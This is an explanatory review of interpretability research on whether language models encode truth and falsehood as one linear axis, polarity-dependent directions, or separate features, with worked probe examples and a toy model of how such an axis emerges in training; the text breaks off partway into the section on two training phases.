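# Whether language models encode truth and falsehood as one axis or as separate features

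## How truth is looked for inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. While it processes a statement such as "The city of Riga is in Latvia", it computes many intermediate numbers. Researchers can often tell from these numbers whether the statement is true, but they disagree about the form the information takes. Truth and falsehood might be two ends of one line, like hot and cold on a thermometer. They might also be two separate things, so that a statement could show signs of neither. Or the pattern might depend on whether the sentence contains a "not", or on its subject. A lie detector for language models can fail on very simple sentences if it assumes the wrong arrangement.

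### From a sentence to a vector

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains that each token becomes a vector (a list of numbers) and then passes through a long series of computations called layers. Each layer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones and runs each token's vector through a small neural network. It adds the results to that vector, which therefore gathers information from layer to layer.

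An activation is the vector that the model computes at a given layer and token. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model studied in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. The Riga sentence therefore produces 32 activations for each token, and a researcher has to choose which to look at.

Most researchers choose the final token, the full stop. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia.", the activation at "Riga" cannot contain anything about "Latvia", because information only flows forwards, while the activation at the full stop can draw on the whole sentence. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, adds that this sentence and "The city of Riga is in Estonia." end in the same token, so a difference between their activations there cannot simply be the difference between two country names.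 Without the full stop, Vicidomini's method scored slightly above chance before the first layer had computed anything. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, provide some direct evidence for choosing this token. They swapped activations between a true and a false version of a sentence, one position at a time, and the swaps at the final word and the full stop changed the model's answer.

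Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object to looking for truth only at the final token. They point out that "The city of Riga is in" has no truth value until the word "Latvia" is added, and the model may not carry that value over to the full stop. Their method therefore searches all the tokens.

### Training a probe

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property of the text from activations. To train one for truth, researchers write many statements on one pattern, some true ("The city of Riga is in Latvia") and some false ("The city of Riga is in Estonia"). They run each statement through the model, record the activation x at the chosen layer and token, and attach the label. Then they look for a vector w and a number b that make this formula come out high for the true statements and low for the false ones:

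p(true) = sigmoid(w·x + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The vector w is a direction in activation space. The dot product w·x, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, is the activation's score on that direction. The number b moves the cut-off, and the sigmoid converts any score to a number between 0 and 1. For example, if activations had only two numbers, the Riga sentence gave x = (2, 1), and training produced w = (1, −0.5) and b = 0, the score would be 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and p(true) would be about 0.82.

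This fitting procedure is logistic regression. Marks and Tegmark prefer a simpler method that needs no fitting. They subtract the average activation of the false statements from the average activation of the true ones. The two methods can give different directions from the same data, because logistic regression tilts w to avoid interference from other properties of the sentences.

Three measurements come up constantly in this literature.

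- AUROC is the chance that a random true statement scores above a random false one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A value of 0 means that every false statement outscores every true one, so the probe has found something that tracks truth perfectly but with the sign reversed. This really happens: Poulis and colleagues get values near 0 in early layers when they apply a probe trained on affirmative city statements to negated ones.
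- Transfer is how well a probe trained on one set of statements works on another, say from cities to the meanings of Spanish words. Good transfer suggests that the probe has picked up something the two sets share. Poor transfer is harder to interpret. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that a shared direction may exist even though training on one narrow set failed to find it.
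- Cosine similarity measures the angle between two directions u and v. The formula is u·v / (|u| |v|), where |u| is the length of u, and the result runs from −1 (opposite) through 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). Ying and colleagues warn that the plain version can hide real agreement. Their activations have 8,192 dimensions but effectively vary along fewer than 100, and the rest mostly add noise, so they also use a version that weights directions by how much the data vary along them.

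### Steering

Probing leaves the model as it was. Steering changes its computation while it runs, either by adding a direction v to an activation or by removing it:

adding: x becomes x + αv, where α sets the strength

removing: x becomes x − (w·x / |w|²) w, here for a probe direction w, which leaves x with a score of zero on w

Suppose the prompt is "The city of Riga is in Estonia. This statement is:" and the model would normally continue with "FALSE". A researcher can add the truth direction to the activations around the end of the statement and see whether "TRUE" becomes more likely. Marks and Tegmark ran such experiments with statements about Spanish words, testing shifts from "FALSE" to "TRUE" and from "TRUE" to "FALSE".

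### Three questions that are easy to run together

Researchers ask three separate questions about truth in a language model: whether it can be read from the activations, what shape its encoding has, and whether the model uses that encoding. People often cite evidence on one of these questions as if it settled another.

A probe's success on statements it never saw in training is some evidence that truth is readable, but other explanations have to be ruled out. The probe might be detecting wording, though in *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) classifiers trained on wording alone did little better than chance on most of the standard truth datasets. It might also be detecting how probable the text is. Negated statements help test this, because the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is still France, which makes the sentence false. Herrmann and Levinstein raise a problem that is much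 harder to rule out. Any usable dataset has to consist of settled, checkable facts, and on such a dataset "true" coincides with "true and easy to verify online" and with "believed by most Westerners", so a good score alone doesn't show which of these the probe has found.

To describe the shape of a model's representation of truth, researchers ask how many directions there are, what angles they make with each other, and whether they stay the same across subjects and kinds of sentence. A probe's accuracy alone doesn't settle these questions, because quite different arrangements of directions can support equally accurate probes.

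A model can contain information without using it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, that an activation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), the philosopher Harding counts something as a representation only if the system uses the information to perform its task. Steering is the main test of this, but it is imperfect. Removing a direction may change nothing because the model has a second copy of the information elsewhere. If adding a direction changes the answer, it may have done so by disturbing some other feature.

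### What is true and what the model has learned

The labels in a truth dataset come from an atlas or a dictionary, but a probe is supposed to read the model's internal state, which can differ from those labels. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo", which is false. A model whose training text never mentioned Bissau has no basis for representing the sentence as true or as false. A researcher who labels it "false" therefore trains the probe to classify the model's lack of information as falsehood.

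Researchers can avoid this problem by using only facts that a model almost certainly learned, as Marks and Tegmark do, or by checking which facts it learned. Vicidomini asked a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to complete 200 prompts from a commonly used dataset of facts, and it gave the right answer for 64. That is a lower bound on how many of the facts it had learned, because a model can learn a fact and still continue the sentence in some other way. Even so, many of the dataset's labels may not describe anything in the model.

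Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad write statements that no model could have learned about, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", where both names are invented. A neither statement is one that the model has no basis for judging true or false. Such a statement can still be true or false. For example, "There are an even number of stars in the Milky Way", from Herrmann and Levinstein, presumably has a definite truth value, but a model could not learn it from any text.

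### Why two labels always give one axis

Most truth probes have only two labels to work with, true and false. That choice fixes part of the answer in advance. Whatever z is, sigmoid(z) + sigmoid(−z) = 1. A two-label probe has to divide all the probability between its two labels, so if

p(true) = sigmoid(w·x + b)

then

p(false) = 1 − p(true) = sigmoid(−w·x − b).

The direction for "false" is −w, the opposite of the direction for "true", so their cosine similarity is −1 for any activations, including random numbers.

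Training a separate probe to detect falsehood does not help. Swapping the labels turns the fitting problem into its mirror image, and the best solution changes from w and b to −w and −b. With the difference of averages the same thing is obvious at a glance, since (false average − true average) is just the original direction with a minus sign. Nor does it help to give each label a vector of its own, u for true and v for false, and let them compete. The standard formula for that reduces to

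p(true) = e^(u·x) / (e^(u·x) + e^(v·x)) = sigmoid((u − v)·x),

so only the difference u − v affects the prediction, and once again there is one axis.

A difference-of-averages probe can separate true statements from false ones perfectly without showing whether a model has one truth feature or two. For example, a tiny model A might have two features, one that is on when the model has support for a statement and one that is on when it has evidence against it. "Riga is in Latvia" then gives (1, 0) and "Riga is in Estonia" gives (0, 1). A tiny model B might have a single feature that is 1 for the true sentence and −1 for the false one. The probe on model A finds the direction (1, −1) and scores the two sentences 1 and −1. A probe on model B gives the same scores, up to scale. Even a statement about an invented city, which would be (0, 0) in model A and 0 in model B, scores 0 in both.

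Adding a third label, for statements that are neither true nor false, removes this constraint. With equal numbers of all three kinds, one direction can be found that separates the true statements from the rest, and another that separates the false statements from the rest. Computed as differences of averages, these directions are (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1) in model A, with a cosine similarity of −0.8. In model B the cosine similarity is still −1. Three-label data can therefore show a departure from a single axis, which two-label data cannot. But a cosine above −1 doesn't by itself show that truth and falsehood are separate features, because one truth axis plus a separate direction for whether the model has any information about the subject can also produce it. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) had already used a probe with three values (true, false and unknown),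 though for what a passage of text had established so far rather than for facts about the world.

The proof shows only that the probe's p(true) and p(false) for a single activation, such as the one for "Riga is in Latvia", must add up to one. Negation consistency is the stronger requirement that p(true) for "Riga is not in Latvia" equal one minus p(true) for the original sentence. A two-label probe can easily violate it, because the two sentences have different activations and the formula does not link their probabilities.

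### Four views and what they predict

On the single-axis view, true and false statements lie towards opposite ends of one line, the truth axis. Marks and Tegmark gave the best-known defence of this view. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues look for something similar, a single flat boundary that separates correct from incorrect outputs across many datasets. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) places untruth "at the negative end of the truthfulness spectrum".

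The polarity view comes from *Truth is Universal*, by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler. Polarity is whether a statement is affirmative or negated. On this view, a general truth direction, t_G, separates true statements from false ones regardless of polarity. A second, polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, also separates them, but the true and false sides are reversed for negated statements.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that true, false and neither each have a separate direction, and that the directions for true and false are not exact opposites.

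Finally, the varying-directions view holds that there are many truth directions, which depend on subject and context. Ying and colleagues describe directions that range from very general to specific to a single domain. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) similarly describes a whole cone of directions (every mixture of a few basic ones, with no negative weights) that strengthens truth behaviour.

Not all of these authors spell out a prediction for every case. The table gives what follows most naturally from each view.

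| View | Negated statements | Statements the model knows nothing about | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single axis | A probe trained on affirmative statements also works on negated ones | They fall on the same line, probably near the middle, with no region of their own | Adding the direction pushes answers towards "true", and subtracting it pushes them towards "false" |
| Polarity | A probe trained only on affirmative statements does badly on negated ones, and reverses them where t_P outweighs t_G | No special prediction | t_G has the same effect on both polarities; t_P has opposite effects on affirmative and negated statements |
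| Three directions | A statement and its negation need not get complementary scores, and both can score low for "true" | They have a direction of their own and score low for both "true" and "false" | Adding the "true" direction differs from subtracting the "false" one |
| Varying directions | Success depends on how close the training statements are to the test statements | Their position can change with the subject | A direction works best in the domain it came from |

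Some of these results would only partly settle the question. Scores that reverse on negated statements would count against a single axis at the layer probed, but they would fit both the polarity view and the varying-directions view. The polarity view and the three-direction view are also compatible, since a model could have one direction that flips under negation and another for statements it has no information about. Results may also depend on the layer. Poulis and colleagues find that the balance between t_P and t_G shifts across layers, so two groups probing the same model at different depths could correctly report different structures.

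## The view that true and false are opposite ends of one axis

If a model has a single truth axis, a probe trained to separate true from false statements about cities should also work on statements about Spanish words, with or without a "not" in them. Cities and Spanish words have little else in common, so it would be hard to explain success another way. Marks and Tegmark tested this on the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA-2. The prediction mostly held in the two larger models, and several later groups reused the datasets to extend or dispute the result.

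### Easy statements, carefully chosen

Marks and Tegmark kept to statements about facts that the models had almost certainly learned. Some place a city in a country, some translate a Spanish word, and some compare two numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They made negated versions by adding "not", and compound versions by joining two city statements with "and" or "or".

They also chose the wrong countries so that a probe couldn't judge a statement by its country alone. China has many large cities, so if they had picked wrong countries evenly, most statements ending in "China" would have been true. Instead, they picked each wrong country as often as it appeared in the true statements. To check that the results didn't depend on tidy templates, they added three rougher collections from earlier research, the largest with 31,960 claims. They also collected 10,000 passages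 of ordinary text that ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. A probe trained on those passages learns what likely text looks like, so it can be compared with probes trained on true and false statements.

The first result came from principal component analysis rather than a probe. This method finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. It doesn't use the true and false labels, so it can't produce a separation by fitting to them. In the 13B and 70B models, true and false statements still formed separate groups along the top two directions. The design of the datasets partly explains this, because the statements within each one differ in little except their truth. But the top direction for the city statements also separated true from false in other datasets, including the rough ones, which the design did not guarantee.

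### The difference-of-averages probe

Marks and Tegmark call their difference-of-averages method mass-mean probing. In symbols:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

p(true) = sigmoid(θ·x)

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average activations for true and false statements. Marks and Tegmark first subtract the dataset's overall average from every activation, so the cut-off can stay at zero.

A small example shows why they don't simply use logistic regression. Suppose activations have two numbers. A true statement adds (1, 0) and a false one subtracts it. A famous city adds (2, 2) and an obscure one subtracts it. The four kinds of statement are then:

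- famous city, true: (3, 2)
- famous city, false: (1, 2)
- obscure city, true: (−1, −2)
- obscure city, false: (−3, −2)

The difference of averages is (2, 0), which points in the direction in which this imaginary model stores truth. It sorts these statements badly, though, because a false statement about a famous city scores higher than a true one about an obscure city. Logistic regression would find (1, −1), which classifies every statement correctly, scoring true ones 1 and false ones −1. It does so by cancelling out fame, and its direction differs from the one in which the model stores truth. A more accurate probe can therefore be a worse guide to how a model represents truth.

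For new statements of the same kind as the training data, Marks and Tegmark add a correction, p(true) = sigmoid(θ·Σ⁻¹x), where Σ measures how activations vary among statements with the same label. They prove that this gives the same direction as logistic regression when the true and false activations follow bell curves of the same shape. For other datasets they use the uncorrected version. In the larger models, the simple probe transferred about as well as logistic regression, and steering with its directions usually had more effect on the model's answers.

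### From numbers to Spanish

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg compares some of Marks and Tegmark's transfer accuracies with those of a classifier that uses only the wording of the statements.

| Training statements | Test statements | 13B model | 70B model | Wording only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish words | 97% | 97% | 49% |
| Cities, plain and negated | Spanish words, negated | 96% | 99% | 50% |
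| "Larger than" only | "Smaller than" | 7% | 55% | 0% |

The first row is probably the best single piece of evidence for a truth axis, because number comparisons and Spanish vocabulary share no subject matter and almost no words, and the wording-only classifier does no better than chance. The third row is a reason for caution. A classifier that sees only words can learn from "larger than" statements that a big first number means "true", and that rule is always wrong for "smaller than" statements. The probe on the 13B model did nearly the same thing. The probe on the 70B model avoided this error but was still close to guessing.

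Text likelihood doesn't explain the probes' successes either. In the 70B model, the probability of a statement about a Spanish word correlates with its truth at 0.95, but for negated statements the correlation is −0.89. Probes trained on the likely and unlikely passages did well on the unnegated Spanish statements but worse than chance on datasets where truth and likelihood are negatively correlated. The probe in the second row of the table scored 99% on that kind of data.

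### Negation, depth and model size

The pattern was less consistent for negated statements. In the early layers of the 13B model, the direction from false to true for plain city statements was opposite to the direction for negated ones. The two directions became perpendicular in later layers and aligned in still later ones.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent something simpler than truth, such as close association. Riga and Latvia go together, while Riga and Estonia don't, and adding "not" to the sentence doesn't change that. Suppose truth contributes a or −a to the first number of an activation, and association contributes b or −b to the second:

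| Statement | Activation |
|---|---|
| Riga is in Latvia | (a, b) |
| Riga is in Estonia | (−a, −b) |
| Riga is not in Latvia | (−a, b) |
| Riga is not in Estonia | (a, −b) |

The difference of averages is (2a, 2b) for the plain statements and (2a, −2b) for the negated ones, so the cosine similarity between the two directions is

(a² − b²) / (a² + b²).

This value is close to −1 when association dominates, is 0 when association and truth are equally strong, and approaches 1 when truth dominates. Marks and Tegmark saw this sequence from layer to layer. In this calculation, training on both kinds of statement helps because the association terms cancel, so the difference of averages for the whole set is (2a, 0). In their experiments, adding opposites to the training data did improve average transfer.

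Model size had a similar effect to depth. In the 7B model, number comparisons clustered by surface features such as whether they contained "eighty". The 13B model separated true comparisons from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 70B model, the direction was the same for both. Marks and Tegmark conclude that larger models develop more abstract features, possibly including truth.

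With this explanation, someone who defends the single axis can accept that a second direction exists. The second direction would represent which words belong together, so it would look like truth only when a dataset has no negations. But the defender then has to make a weaker claim, that the single axis exists in the later layers of capable models rather than in language models in general.

### One boundary for many tasks

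Marks and Tegmark used short, simple statements. Liu and colleagues used a much broader set of 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task, including trivia questions, summaries and descriptions of structured data. They looked for a single flat boundary between true and false, which amounts to looking for a single truth direction perpendicular to that boundary.

A logistic regression probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a popular set of questions for measuring how truthful models are, scored 82% on new questions from the same set but only 54% on eight other datasets. When probes were trained on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and tested on three other kinds, accuracy on Llama-2-7B-chat rose to 69% with logistic regression and 70% with the difference of averages. Asking the model directly whether each answer was correct gave 65%. On Mistral-7B, the difference-of-averages probe reached 77%.

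Accuracy generally rose as Liu and colleagues added more kinds of training task, but ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. One would expect this if the datasets share a direction and each mixes it with its own quirks. Adding examples from one dataset only gives a more precise measurement of the same quirks, whereas the quirks of different datasets tend to cancel out.

Still, 70% is far below the near-perfect scores on city statements. Some of the shortfall must come from the labels, since they cover facts the model never learned. But when Liu and colleagues included examples from the test datasets in training, logistic regression's score rose from 69% to 79% overall, and from 64% to 90% on one set of news summaries. The score for the difference of averages rose only from 70% to 72%. Logistic regression had evidently found something specific to those datasets, but it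 may not have been truth. GPT-4 wrote many of the false answers, and a probe might partly learn to recognise GPT-4's style.

Liu and colleagues' result supports a universal truth detector more directly than it supports one axis at one place in the model. They trained a small probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) rather than on a single layer, kept the heads that did best on their validation data, and joined the outputs into one long vector. A single boundary in that joined space can use quite different directions in different heads.

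*How well do truth probes generalise*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports similar results from a separate test on Llama-2-13B-chat. The researcher trained about 1,500 probes, using eight methods, 18 datasets and ten layers. In the middle and later layers, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of the accuracy that a probe could reach by training on the test dataset itself. The best, a difference-of-averages probe, recovered 92.8%. These figures slightly overstate the probes' success, because random guessing would already recover 56% of the best possible accuracy if that were 90%. The datasets also clustered by the earlier paper they came from, which suggests that question format matters. The researcher reads the results as evidence for one general notion of truth but allows that the model might represent truth in several different, highly correlated ways.

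In a comment on the post, however, Marks wrote that in the 13B model, negated training statements mostly helped with other negated statements and often made transfer to plain ones slightly worse. Marks had also never got "or" statements to transfer well to or from the other datasets, and didn't know why.

### Which models have a consistent direction

Bao and colleagues, in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, asked whether the failures on negated statements came from the probes or from the models. In eight Llama models, they trained four kinds of probe on plain statements about each of six topics (animals, cities, chemical symbols, scientific facts, inventors and Spanish words), then tested them on the negated versions. They counted an AUROC above 0.5 as a success.

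| Model | Topics on which probes transferred to negated statements |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

The newer 8B model matches the older 13B one, so general capability seems to predict success better than size alone. From Llama-2-13B-chat upwards, Bao and colleagues also got similar results with all four probes, even though one was a small neural network rather than a linear probe. They conclude that the inconsistency comes from the weaker models, and that a simple linear probe is enough once a model has a consistent direction.

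The pattern is clear, but the passing threshold is low, since a probe with an AUROC of 0.55 would pass. The choice of layer could also affect the result. Bao and colleagues used one layer per model, around the 12th or 13th of 32 for Llama-3.1-8B. Poulis and colleagues found reversed scores on negated city statements in layers 4 to 10 of the instruct version, but their probe classified those statements well from the middle layers onwards. Bao and colleagues therefore tested this model close to where its behaviour changes, and a deeper layer might have given a better score than four out of six.

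A control experiment shows that probes can't find a truth direction in just anything, even with thousands of adjustable numbers. Bao and colleagues replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones and trained the same probes on statements about animals. The AUROCs on held-out statements fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

They then trained probes on all the simple statements, plain and negated, and tested them on harder material. On Llama-3.1-8B the probes transferred to "and" and "or" statements for all six topics, though "or" was clearly harder for three of them. They also transferred to two question-answering tests, the multiple-choice exam MMLU and the trivia set TriviaQA. Adding worked examples to the prompt generally helped, and on MMLU, getting three of the five examples wrong made almost no difference. The probes were responding to the final answer rather than to the general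 reliability of the text before it.

Surprisingly, probes trained on simple statements generally beat probes trained on MMLU itself. The reason may be label noise, since an 8B model has learned most of the simple facts but not the answers to many exam questions.

Bao and colleagues also tested the probe as a filter for a model's own answers. They sampled 20 answers to each TriviaQA question from Llama-3.1-8B, and 55% of the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were correct. These figures imply that it accepted about 93% of the correct answers and about 65% of the wrong ones. The direction therefore carries over to the model's own answers, but much more weakly than the results on city statements would suggest.

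Further training doesn't seem to move the direction much. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), probes trained on the base version of Mistral-7B classified city statements in its instruction-tuned version with 95.8% accuracy, against 95.9% for probes trained on that version directly. For Spanish words, the base-version probes did better, at 89% against 84%. Liu and colleagues similarly found that their boundary worked better, without refitting, after they had trained the model to judge answers.

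### Facts to recall and answers to work out

Nearly all of the strongest results involve facts that a model can recall. Poulis and colleagues compared such facts with statements that take several steps to check, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" or "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". Probes trained directly on the multi-step statements started working in later layers than probes for simple facts did. The directions for simple facts became stable in the later layers, while those for counting and arithmetic did so less clearly. Transfer fell considerably when a statement needed a few steps.

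This is evidence against a single axis for every kind of truth, but it isn't decisive. If a model hasn't finished computing a sum by the full stop, it can't yet represent whether the statement is true, so the axis could still be universal. That explanation would be more convincing if the directions for arithmetic eventually aligned with those for facts, but so far the evidence that they do is weak.

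### What good transfer shows

If a probe trained on one set of statements transfers well to another, a shared direction separates true from false in both. As Ying and colleagues point out, the model could still have other truth directions that work in only one domain.

A model with three numbers per activation is enough to show how. Say the first number records truth for every subject, the second only for cities and the third only for Spanish words:

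| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | (1, 1, 0) | (−1, −1, 0) |
| Spanish words | (1, 0, 1) | (−1, 0, −1) |

A difference-of-averages probe trained on cities learns the direction (2, 2, 0). It gives every true Spanish statement a score of 2 and every false one −2, so it transfers perfectly. A probe trained on Spanish words learns (2, 0, 2) and transfers perfectly to cities. Yet the cosine similarity between the two directions is only 0.5, and transfer experiments alone would never reveal that two of the model's three truth features each apply to only one subject.

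The number of directions that classify truth well doesn't settle the matter either. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on many domains at once, removed its direction from the activations, trained another, and repeated this until they had five mutually perpendicular directions. All five classified truth well across the domains, but this could still be consistent with a single axis. For example, if the average activations for true and false statements differ by (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), each of the five numbers can separate the statements on its own, even though the model has only one underlying difference spread across all of them.

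Marks and Tegmark discuss a theorem about removing the difference-of-averages direction from the activations of any two-label dataset. Removing it makes the two averages equal, and a linear probe can then do no better than give every statement the same score. One direction is therefore always enough to account for everything a linear probe can use in a two-label dataset, however the model represents truth internally. A better test of the single axis would remove the direction learned from one topic and check whether a new probe could still learn to tell true statements from false ones in another.

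Transfer doesn't get around the limits of two-label data either, because a model with separate features for truth and falsehood would pass all these tests if it used the same pair for every subject. Marks and Tegmark might have got some help from one of their rougher datasets, in which human raters had marked statements as true, false or neither, but they kept only the first two groups. The third label would still have made an imperfect test, because the ratings described the statements and not what LLaMA-2 had learned.

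## How training could produce a single axis

Nobody labels a language model's training text as true or false, and training rewards only good predictions of the next token, so it isn't obvious why a truth axis should form. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation and test it on a model small enough to analyze by hand. They present it as one possible explanation, and probably not the only one.

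### True statements near true statements

According to the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to claim that the Earth is flat. A model that tracks whether the text so far is true can therefore predict the rest of it better.

The idea builds on *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023), which suggests that reliable sources share features such as a formal style, and that a model learns to recognise them as a group. When the researchers fine-tuned the chat model Alpaca on truthful answers to some questions, its truthfulness on unrelated questions rose from 39% to 74%. Training on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%. They also trained small models on equations from named,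 invented sources. A probe could predict whether a model's answer would be truthful, but it was less accurate when no group of sources was consistently reliable. Ravfogel and colleagues removed the names and all other stylistic clues, so their model can identify a false statement only if it has learned the facts.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested the hypothesis on real text, using 71,274 descriptions of events from 2,913 articles. Annotators had marked each event as certainly true or certainly false.

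- The certain-false rate was 0.0209, or about 2%.
- If events were independent, two from the same article would both be certain-false with probability 0.0209² ≈ 0.00044. The observed figure was 0.0009, about twice as high.
- Put another way, if one event in an article is certain-false, the chance that another one is too rises from about 2% to about 4%.

This is weaker support than it looks. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the documents as news articles, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) took them from Wikipedia for *MAVEN*. More importantly, Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), who added the labels for *MAVEN-FACT*, told annotators to judge only from the text. "Certain-false" therefore means that the article reports that something didn't happen. If an article correctly states that a band never played a planned concert, the concert is labeled certain-false even though the article contains no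 falsehood. The check shows that events that didn't happen cluster together. False statements may well cluster too, but these data don't measure that.

### What one hidden bit is worth

The toy task reduces the hypothesis to four-token sequences, each made up of a subject x, an attribute y, a second subject x′ and a second attribute y′. Each subject has one correct attribute, g(x). With probability ρ, both attributes are correct, as in "Riga Latvia Lima Peru". Otherwise both are random, as in "Riga Kenya Lima Norway". A single bit T, which the model never sees directly, records whether the attributes are correct or random.

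Suppose the model has learned all the facts but ignores T. With A possible attributes, its best prediction for the last token gives

p(correct attribute) = ρ + (1 − ρ)/A

p(any particular wrong attribute) = (1 − ρ)/A

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that works out T from the first pair has a loss of zero on true sequences, because it can be certain of the answer. On false ones it can do no better than guess, with a loss of log₂ A bits. For large A, the difference between the average losses of the two models approaches the binary entropy of ρ:

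H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This formula measures the uncertainty about T itself, which is exactly what the better model has removed.

- At ρ = 0.5, H = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 bit per sequence, the largest possible saving.
- At ρ = 0.99, H ≈ 0.014 + 0.066 ≈ 0.08 bits, about a twelfth as much.

At ρ = 0.99, about four fifths of the reduction in loss from using T comes from the 1% of sequences that are false. A model that ignores T always gives the correct attribute a probability of about 0.99, so it has an extra 6.6 bits of loss on each false sequence.

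The toy task assumes that the two statements are always both true or both false, which makes the incentive much stronger than the corpus figures suggest. By a rough calculation from those figures, knowing whether one earlier event was certain-false saves only about 0.0003 bits, compared with about 0.15 bits under perfect correlation at the same rate. A real document has many earlier statements to learn from, and false statements surely cluster more strongly in some kinds of text than in Wikipedia, but the incentive for a real model could still be far weaker than in the toy task.

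### Comparing the prediction with the text

The simplest version of the model has one layer. Every subject and attribute has its own coordinate for input, and another for predicting it as output. The layer applies a learned matrix W to each token's vector and averages the results over the tokens so far. Ravfogel and colleagues looked at W after training and found that it did roughly this:

W e_x = −α₁ e_x + β₁ u_g(x)

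W e_y = α₂ e_g⁻¹(y) − β₂ u_y

Here e is an input coordinate, u is an output coordinate, g⁻¹(y) is the subject that attribute y belongs to, and all four coefficients are positive. For example, "Riga" adds a prediction of "Latvia" and subtracts "Riga", while "Latvia" adds "Riga" and subtracts the prediction of "Latvia".

If all the coefficients are 1, the pair "Riga Latvia" gives

−Riga + Riga + Latvia − Latvia = 0

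If the text has "Kenya" instead, and Kenya belongs with Nairobi, the sum is

−Riga + Nairobi + Latvia − Kenya

None of these terms cancel. The squared length of what remains is 4 for the false pair and 0 for the true one. With other coefficients, the true pair's terms cancel only partly, but the false pair's squared length is always larger, by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂.

### From a difference in length to a direction

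A difference in length does not by itself create a truth axis, because the remainders for different false pairs point in different directions. The remainder for "Nairobi Latvia" is −Nairobi + Riga + Kenya − Latvia, the exact opposite of the remainder for "Riga Kenya". The activations for these two false pairs therefore have the same average as those for the true pairs "Riga Latvia" and "Nairobi Kenya". No linear boundary can separate the false pairs from the true ones, because the two averages would have to lie on opposite sides of it, and they are the same point.

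Normalisation solves this problem. It is a standard step in language models that rescales every activation to a fixed length. In the toy model, the activation at the attribute also contains the token's own vector and a vector p that marks its position, each of length 1. The remainder enters at half strength because the layer averages over two tokens. Before normalisation, then, the squared length is 2 for a true pair and 2 + 4/4 = 3 for a false one. Dividing by the length leaves a component along p of

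- 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for every true pair
- 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 for every false pair

Any cut-off between these values separates true from false perfectly. The position vector p was the same in every sequence, so it contained no information about truth. It has now become a truth direction because a mismatch takes up part of the fixed length and leaves less for everything else, including p.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove this in general. Their theorem on linear separation states that, at the attribute token, a model with this W has no linear separator without normalisation. With normalisation it has one whenever 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂ is not zero. If α₁ = α₂ = α, β₁ = β₂ = β and the position terms cancel, they give a margin of at least

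δ = (1 / (2√2)) · (1 − 1 / √(1 + α² + β²))

The proof omits the factor of one half from the averaging. Restoring it changes α² + β² to (α² + β²)/4, which makes the margin smaller but doesn't change the conclusion.

A second theorem, on sharpening, explains how the model benefits. At the second subject, say Lima, the model has to predict the final token. After a true first pair, the correct attribute's score exceeds every other attribute's by at least

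min(β₁, β₂) / (3L)

where L is the length of the activation before normalisation. (This is a condensed form of their bound.) After a false first pair, the gap is exactly 0. The uncancelled prediction of "Latvia" is still there, and it ties with the new prediction of "Peru". True sequences also have a smaller L, which widens the gap further. The model is thus confident after a true statement and hesitant after a false one, much as the task requires.

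Training can produce this arrangement by itself. Ravfogel and colleagues show that, in a simplified version without position vectors, three large training steps from zero are enough to reach it approximately, with errors that shrink as the number of facts grows.

In this simplest model, the separation appeared even when every training sequence was true. This complicates the co-occurrence hypothesis, because it shows that the separation can arise as a by-product of learning facts. When Ravfogel and colleagues also let the model learn which tokens to attend to, and trained it only on true sequences, it learned to ignore the first pair and no truth direction formed. With one false sequence in a thousand, a direction did form, though it took longer than with more false sequences. In the more flexible model, co-occurrence seems to matter because it keeps the earlier statement useful for prediction.

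### Facts first, truth later

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained all parts of a one-layer model on 512 subjects with ρ = 0.99. Training had two phases.

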